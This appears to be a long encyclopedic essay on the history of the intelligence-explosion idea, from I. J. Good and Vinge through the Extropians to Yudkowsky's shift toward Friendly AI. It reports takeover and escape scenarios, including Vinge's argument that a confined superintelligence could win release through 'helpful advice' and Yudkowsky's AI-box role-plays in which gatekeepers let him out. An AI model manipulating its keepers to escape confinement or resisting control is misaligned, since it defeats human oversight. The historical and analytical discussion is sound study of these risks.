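# The intelligence explosion in singularitarian, AI-risk and Landian accelerationist thought

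## The feedback argument and the people who use it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence, in which each improvement makes the next one easier or faster to reach. Recursive self-improvement would drive it, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades most of the people who discussed it were science-fiction writers, internet forum users and a handful of academics. AI companies and governments now discuss it too. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, tells heads of government to prepare for the possibility, which it describes as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Alan Chan wrote it with many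 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

People who take the idea seriously disagree about what would be improving itself, how fast and how far the improvement would go, and whether anyone should want it.

### The argument in steps

Good's reasoning is short enough to set out in full:

1. People build a machine that surpasses every human being at intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
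3. So this machine can design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one is better than its own designer.
4. The new machine can do the same again, and the step repeats until intelligence is far beyond the human level.

The philosopher David Chalmers examined this reasoning premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010) and located its weak point between steps 3 and 4. A machine may be able to design something better than itself, but the improvements could shrink with each generation. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains continue forever but compound to a total of only about 21%. An explosion therefore also requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity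 to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, and his main illustration compares Alan Turing with an average person. The gap in ability between them is fairly small relative to the range of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person has designed nothing much. The example is suggestive but weak, because it compares two people at one moment and leaves open whether the tenth generation of machine designers would find gains as large as the first did. His other defence, that the thesis need not hold without limit, seems stronger. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence (intelligence far beyond that of any human), the thesis has to hold only for those steps, and only for one kind of system.

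The feedback argument also depends on how the first machine was made. Chalmers points out that a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, would count as human-level AI, but making the simulation more exact would not make it any cleverer. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

Critics often object that intelligence is not one quantity, so it makes no sense to talk of more and more of it. Chalmers replies that the argument works with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers write programs that are better programmers still. An explosion in programming ability would then raise only those other abilities that improve with it or that good programmers can build into their successors. Skill at science might well be among them, but it is harder to argue that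 wisdom would be.

### Four claims under one name

Writers on both sides tend to conflate four claims. One is that the feedback loop closes, meaning that AI systems come to do the work of producing better AI systems. This is a matter of degree and is already partly true. GovAI cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that as of August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

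*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops that run through improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Each round of software improvement requires training a new model, while expanding chip production requires building new factories, so software has the shortest delays and AI will probably automate it first.

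A closed loop need not accelerate. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term recursive self-improvement even when people still do almost all the work, or when the gains soon fizzle out. Acceleration is therefore a further claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, explained it by comparison with a nuclear chain reaction in a 2007 post for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a hundred improvements would lead to ninety more, then eighty-one, and the process would die out after about a thousand in total.

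Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Progress can be very fast without accelerating. Ord describes a feedback loop that just makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of ordinary progress. That would meet GovAI's description of an intelligence explosion even if research never sped up again.

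Another claim is that the process goes far before it stops. It might level off at the limits of what any mind could do, but Ord lists several points where it could stall sooner, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. A feedback loop could accelerate sharply for a year and still stop not very far above human ability.

Neither the speed of the process nor the level of intelligence it reaches settles whether the result is good or bad. Chalmers declines to say which it would be, and mentions the end of disease and the end of all sentient life as possible outcomes. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), likewise separates an "explosion thesis" from an "unfriendliness thesis", and adds an "inevitability thesis" with its own arguments.

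### What the strength of the feedback decides

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time in years, dI/dt is the speed at which I is rising, and c is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent p sets how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further progress. Doubling I multiplies dI/dt by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1, and about 2.8 if p is 1.5. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) discusses the same law as a model of the growth of knowledge.

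Take c = 1 per year and start with I = 1.

| p | I after 1 year | I after 10 years | Time taken by the first, second and third fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | 1.4 years each |
| 1.5 | 4 | no value: infinite after 2 years | 12 months, 6 months, 3 months |

With p = 0.5, each machine is better than the last and absolute progress keeps getting quicker, but each fourfold rise takes twice as long as the one before. With p = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With p = 1.5, each fourfold rise takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many fit into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24.

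Cleverer researchers get more done, which raises p, but they also use up the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. Economists who study the question usually report a related number, the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simplest models, where AI does all the research and the supply of computing power stays fixed, r is above 1 if and only if p is.

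The second column of the table is a reason for caution about any such number. After one year the three worlds stand at 2.25, 2.7 and 4, which may be hard to tell apart because measures of machine intelligence are rough. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale mostly doesn't affect whether the curve goes to infinity, because if a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm.

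Nothing physical goes to infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects intelligence to do so. It may have a ceiling, since matter and energy are finite. Also, if designing and training a successor always takes at least some minimum time, even a few hours, only a finite number of successors can appear before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by that date is finite. Ord considers it plausible that intelligence would first grow at human speed, then its growth rate would climb as machines take over the research, then it would grow exponentially at a steady machine speed, and finally it would plateau.

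In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted an equation of the p-above-1 kind to the history of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact date, which has now passed without incident, was mostly a joke, as the essayist Scott Alexander explains in *1960*. Human beings take a generation to reproduce, so their numbers cannot double faster than that even in ideal conditions. The curve still described a real and very long acceleration, and actual growth departed from it only in the 1970s. Sandberg defends such models on similar grounds. He argues that a model can fit well for a time and then break down, and that a predicted infinity is a sign that something else must take over before then.

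In debates about AI, the singularity is the point beyond which change driven by superhuman intelligence can no longer be foreseen, and writers differ on what would cause it. Some critics mistakenly dismiss the idea as unphysical because in mathematics a singularity is a point where a curve goes to infinity. Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, and found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. Yudkowsky's 2007 post sorts the main meanings into three schools. The inventor Ray Kurzweil represents the view that technology as a whole accelerates along smooth and predictable curves. The novelist Vernor Vinge held that nobody can predict what minds greater than ours will do. Yudkowsky placed himself in the third, with Good. He observed that the strong versions conflict, since anyone who projects today's computing trends to 2099 is making the kind of forecast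 Vinge ruled out, and is also assuming that superhuman researchers would not speed up the trend.

### Who expects it, and who wants it

The singularitarians, active mostly in the 1990s and 2000s, expected a singularity and worked to bring it about. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserved the word for someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable "and who works to that end". Most of them thought intelligence in any form could improve itself, including human brains with computer implants as well as AI. They hoped the singularity would bring endless growth for every human being, though Yudkowsky already allowed that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us.

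AI-risk writers argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy or disempower humanity. In their account, the AI system improves itself. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, stresses that AI is largely digital, so developers or the system itself can redesign it quickly. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger, argues that most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people. Two ideas support this claim. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental drives are subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, that are useful for almost any final goal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. MacAskill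 and Moorhouse also worry about the explosion but don't see it as all or nothing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect both large gains and a range of dangers, including seizures of power by the people who control the machines.

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks the self-improving system is capitalism. Landian accelerationism treats technology and markets as one process, technocapital, in which each speeds up the other, and regards this process as itself a machine intelligence. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master". He sides with the process but does not claim that it will be good for human beings.

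Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and markets to advance as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, a view they credit to Land in a footnote. In their account, civilisation as a whole improves itself, with markets steering resources to whatever helps it grow. They want to hasten the "technocapital singularity", which they welcome as the way for intelligence to spread to the stars, and they say they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

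## From I. J. Good to Vernor Vinge, 1959–1993

In June 1959, before any of these camps existed, IBM published *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* by I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The report grew out of a lecture at an IBM laboratory, and most of its 17 pages concern neurons and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

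Good described the explosion in the last two paragraphs. He wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how anyone might do that.

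Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machines and having a great many excellent ones. This is an early argument for a fast takeoff. Good concluded from it that researchers should also work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computer programs, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989.

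### The 1965 paper

The most quoted version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he drafted in 1963 from two conference talks. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a stricter condition than Good's in 1959, which required only that the machine be good enough to design a better one. The 1959 condition is closer to what people now mean by automating AI research, since a system could meet it without being better than people at everything.

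The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gives little direct argument for this, and the closest he comes is a discussion of what such a machine would be worth. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. It might also solve problems created by "microbes and men". But he is unsure whether its value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He also raises ethical questions about the machine itself, such as whether it could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

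Good's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, puts a full stop just before it. The condition is strange because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to make it so.

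Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The second came from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The argument depends heavily on this guess, because it implies that machines would soon go from human-level intelligence to something much greater, but Good offers no support for the figure.

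In the conclusions, Good judged it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His forecast about method has proved far more accurate. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and to be good with language.

Very little of the paper is about the explosion. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of its 58 pages, and much of that is about chess programs and the number of neurons in the brain. The two sections on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings take up 24 pages. Good seems to have regarded the explosion as a reason for studying the brain, and the neural theory as his actual contribution.

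### "Survival" and "extinction"

Late in life Good changed the opening sentence, though not in print. The documentary film-maker James Barrat reports this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. After Good's death, Barrat visited Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. Pendleton recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later found a document that confirmed it, a short third-person autobiography that Good had submitted in 1998 on receiving a Computer Pioneer Award from the IEEE Computer Society. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

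In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good says he wrote the sentence about survival during the Cold War and "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thinks international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and adds that he "thinks we are lemmings".

The reversal is probably genuine. Barrat quotes the document directly, and it repeats a phrase from the 1965 paper about man building the machine "in his own image". But all the evidence comes through one friend of Good's and Barrat himself, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI and welcomed the find. Barrat is also sometimes careless about dates. He places Good's assessment of the perceptron for IBM in 1960, a year after the report came out. Virginia Tech, Good's university, kept the word "survival" when it reissued the opening of the 1965 paper in 2005, but a reprint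 would normally keep the original wording.

Barrat, who had previously counted Good among the optimists, calls the change a "U-turn". That overstates it, because in 1959 Good had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes. By 1998 he thought it more likely because of his view of rivalry between nations. The 1998 passage contains no new argument about what the machines would want.

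### Putting a date on it

Good's dates were guesses. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to calculate one. Solomonoff listed six future milestones, among them a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine with many times the capacity of all the world's computer scientists. Two equations cover the last stretch:

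dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set at 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper, and Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost every four years, as people were then doing. Together the equations give:

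dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth rate depends on its square, as in the previous section's growth law with p equal to 2. Any positive spending therefore takes c to infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". It arrives in 4.6 years when R is 1, 11.1 years when R is 0.1, and 21.5 years when R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

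Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives the 11-year figure, which puts the infinity point around 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations would break down, but still expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Solomonoff acknowledged two weaknesses in the calculation. It assumes that more researchers will always mean proportionally faster progress, and for undiscovered technologies Solomonoff admitted having only "a faith based on performance of the past". It also estimates when the hardware will arrive but simply assumes that the software will be available. Solomonoff thought the general theory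 of problem solving was the main bottleneck and might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

Solomonoff was both excited and uneasy about the result. A scientific community a hundred times larger might produce a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year, yet people had made poor use of nuclear energy even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and he thought it would be foolish to use any technology that people could not understand.

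The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) used a simpler method, extending the trend in computer hardware until it reached the power of the human brain. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the hardware of the day could be ten billion times too weak.

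### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge's 1993 paper, for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, opens by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge based this largely on the trend in computer hardware, citing Moravec. AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying it would be a surprise if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

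Vinge saw four routes to it:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so, together with their users.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first of these is Good's machine. To Vinge, what the superhuman mind was made of mattered less than the progress it would drive, including the creation of still greater minds in still less time. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary technical progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge believed, there would just be a glut of technical riches.

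Vinge argues that forecasting fails beyond this point partly because of the speed of change. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. Changes that people expected in a million years, if ever, might come within the next century.

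Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in some deeper way. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably never arrive at a human insight. People trying to imagine a strongly superhuman mind are in the dog's position. Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed this early, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

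This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but not every forecast, and Vinge made several. For example, he predicted that superhuman minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and might copy and merge parts of themselves. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected critics' responses to Vinge's idea of the singularity.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He cited only Good's 1965 paper, and his criticism is less fair to the 1959 report, but he did go further than Good. He thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the scariest outcome. Superhuman minds might still have uses for minds of about human ability and might keep them as components in larger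 systems. Some of these components might be so single-minded that people today would consider them mentally ill.

Even the best case troubled Vinge. People might become their own successors and live as long as they liked, but a mind that stayed the same size would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. To avoid that, it would have to keep growing, and it might eventually feel little in common with the person it had been. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit into ordinary ideas of good and evil.

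### Confinement, and the alternative of better human minds

Vinge didn't think anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that somebody else made it first. Good gave much the same reason for pessimism five years later.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or building strict rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge considered confinement impractical, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The example makes it plausible that a machine that wanted to escape could do so if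 its keepers acted on its advice, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would want to escape. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Whether it would depends on how much capability the rules remove, which Vinge did not estimate.

Vinge thought people could still influence how the process started. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, though it may be hard to know which push is right. The paper's main proposal is "intelligence amplification", which means improving human minds with computers and networks. Vinge thought this would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, since in people the hardest development problems are already solved. It was also happening without anyone planning it. A person with a PhD and a good workstation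 could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, which recalls Good's remark in 1965 that a chess player could already use a computer as "rough paper".

Vinge had hoped this route would prove clearly safer, but admitted that it had not. A reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also have aggression that evolved over millions of years, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be much more benign. So Vinge recommended the research mainly because it would give people more options.

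### If no singularity comes

The 1993 paper also describes how the forecast could fail. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than Moravec supposed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge returned to this possibility several times. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned an audience of programmers against believing any "single grand projection" and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios. In another, software fails to keep up with hardware. For this case he half-jokingly proposed a law that the most software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add a fixed amount, so exponential progress in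 chips would yield only linear progress in what computers could do.

Later that year, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", but still the most likely non-catastrophic future. He now thought that how good it would be depended largely on its speed. If the transition took years, he saw many reasons for hope. If it took less than about 100 hours and came without obvious warning, it would be more like a natural disaster, and people probably could not plan for it. He still favoured intelligence amplification because it might let researchers keep up with events, even if it did not slow those events down.

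The fullest account of a future without a singularity is Vinge's (2007) talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In it, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins when ever larger software projects collapse. Nobody can make proper use of faster chips, so demand for them falls and manufacturers stop improving them, even though no physical limit prevents further improvement. Research that depends on better computers then stagnates too. Software has not stalled like this so far, and AI systems already do some of the work of improving it.

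Vinge described three ways history might continue after such a failure. In one, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns and ends in a war that destroys civilisation. In another, a smaller and richer population enjoys a long golden age. The third is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which Vinge found more plausible than the golden age. He thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope of surviving such a cycle.

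Vinge had also become less worried about extermination. According to the foundation's summary of the talk, he thought AI systems would be wise enough to keep people around as a backup, since human intelligence can work without massive connectivity. When the host asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said "about four hours."

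## Extropians, the SL4 list and the Singularity Summits, 1988–2012

Many of Vinge's keenest readers were Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts who wanted to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Adam Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the group to 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow (born Max O'Connor and Tom Bell) started the magazine *Extropy*. They meant the name as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. They promised articles in the first issue on topics including AI, life extension, space colonisation and libertarian politics. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, and its email list soon became more influential than the magazine.

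Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg argued on that list, as did Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment. Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy, was another regular, and Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Bostrom later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the singularity among other subjects, and Sandberg joined him there. Some critics now treat Extropianism as part of a single ideology they call TESCREAL, but Extropians disagreed about the singularity from early on.

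### The 1998 symposium on Vinge

Hanson thought that people had held thousands of conversations about the singularity without staying on one point long enough to test it. So for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, published the 13 responses with Vinge's replies, and then opened a two-week discussion on the Extropians list. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute.

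More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that anything much smarter would follow at once. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and had not yet worked out how to raise it. He thought speeding up a human-like mind would help less than people supposed, because such a mind would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. He also did not think that a superintelligence could transform the world in weeks. It would need money and people's cooperation, and businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

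Vinge replied that most people he talked to had the opposite doubt and found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. He argued that computers can run simulations faster than human brains can, so progress might look almost vertical to humans. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, added that a computer's simulations could also be larger and more detailed, and mentioned the chess computer Deep Blue. This only partly answers More. A computer can simulate chess perfectly, but the delays More described came largely from experiments and organisations, which nobody can simulate well enough to avoid the wait.

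Vinge also suggested a way to tell whether the singularity was coming. He would bet on software stalling if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering. If the most powerful systems instead came from non-deterministic methods closer to biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. His timing was a little early, but the description fits the large neural networks that developers now train rather than write line by line.

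Hanson's own comment disputed the feedback loop. He argued that people imagine an engineer making itself 1% smarter and assume the task is just as hard after the easy improvements run out. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up. Computers had made chip designers far more productive, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not accelerated.

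Vinge's reply to Hanson barely touched on this, so Hanson looked for a better case for explosive growth. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's argument the closest he had seen to a coherent one. Computer performance doubles every couple of years while the engineers stay the same. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the computers they design, they would think twice as fast after the first two-year doubling. The next doubling would then take one year, the one after that six months, then three, and performance would reach infinity after four years. This corresponds to p = 2 in the growth law from the first section, the same exponent as in Solomonoff's equations.

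Later figures on chips can be used to check how much Hanson's objection matters. Becker cites a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, who found that the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold. Chip design clearly became much harder, and Becker takes this as evidence of diminishing returns. But a two-million-fold rise is about 21 doublings and an eighteenfold rise is only about 4.2, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors, which is roughly an r of 5 for hardware.

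In the simplest model, p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 5 lowers p from 2 to 1.8. Each doubling in Yudkowsky's series would then take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the series would reach infinity after about 4.7 years instead of four. Hanson was right that the work gets harder, but on these figures not fast enough to stop the acceleration. However, the calculation includes thinking as the only input, so it does not address More's objection, since faster designers would still have to wait for laboratories and chip factories.

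In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from economic history that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly a century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward only if it greatly raised the rate of return on investment.

Hanson argued more successfully against Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He said that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that people, who can, should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He was still drawn to the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson found little to object to in that version.

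Near the end of the two weeks, Yudkowsky protested that he was not alone in defending a "strong" singularity, and named Moravec and Drexler as allies. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis of it. The two resumed the argument in a long online debate in 2008.

### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he told the Extropians about his new web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, advertised it as containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. His contribution to the 1998 symposium gives the reasoning:

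1. Questions of morality have true answers.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding those answers, and more likely to act on them.
3. So people should create one quickly and leave it to work out what is good.

Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that he did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. If they did kill everyone, he argued, they would have reasons that their victims would accept if clever enough to understand them. He openly assumed that morality was more than a product of evolution, and allowed that he could be "suicidally wrong" if it was not.

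Step 2 is the weak step, even if one accepts step 1. It assumes that anything able to discover what is good would also tend to care about it, and Yudkowsky gave no argument for this.

The same reasoning led him to oppose building human wishes into an AI. If programmers told a machine to serve humans, the words "serve" and "humans" might come to mean something else to it. He thought a machine whose goals all rested on logic would be safer, because it would stop working if its reasoning went wrong. He wrote that nobody should try to control an AI except with truthful logic.

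Vinge said he felt "great emotional resonance" with all this, and that the feeling made him wary. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, though he added that this is sometimes true.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to bring about the Singularity by having programmers write a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human but could improve itself. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, though he did not consider these the most likely dates. He expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, to lead to a war that could kill everyone, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist first.

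The plan called for an open-source AI architecture and a commercial industry around it. Yudkowsky thought the industry should begin with tools that help people write and debug software, a business that now exists, because he saw source code as AI's natural domain. He looked to Silicon Valley millionaires for funding, which they would donate to a nonprofit institute.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose at this stage was to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky now understood seed AI better and thought a small private team might be able to build one, so he dropped the open-source plan and said the new industry might be unnecessary.

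Yudkowsky was gathering people as well as money. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013), Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", which Yudkowsky later adopted. Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a separate mailing list for singularitarians, who needed his approval to join. The better-known SL4 list followed in 2001. Its name stands for "shock level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly.

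SL4 was also the setting for an informal test of Vinge's claim that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in text conversations with two people who each felt sure they could refuse to release it, and both let him out. He never published the conversations, and two cases are a very small sample, but the results made some readers less confident in human gatekeepers.

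### The belief that changed

*The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky first published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001, shows him partway through a change of mind. He still thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that about 150,000 people died every day, so a delay would mean many more deaths. He also argued that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. But he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and now called this only probably true. He considered it unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to people.

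Later in 2001 the Institute published his book-length treatment of what he called Friendly AI, which reversed his advice about goals. He now said that programmers had to give the AI a goal deliberately. They also had to make it treat its description of that goal as a fallible approximation of what they meant, and correct the description as it learned more. Otherwise a programmer's mistake could survive every round of self-improvement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the goal should be, roughly, to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

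He stopped believing that a smarter mind would find the right values by itself. He came to accept what is now called the orthogonality thesis, and with it the danger that programmers would accidentally give a machine the wrong goal. He still believed in the feedback loop and in a fast takeoff. When he trusted the machine to find the right values, he had welcomed a fast takeoff because it would end death and poverty sooner. Now his confidence in an intelligence explosion added to his fear, because a fast takeoff would leave nobody time to correct an error.

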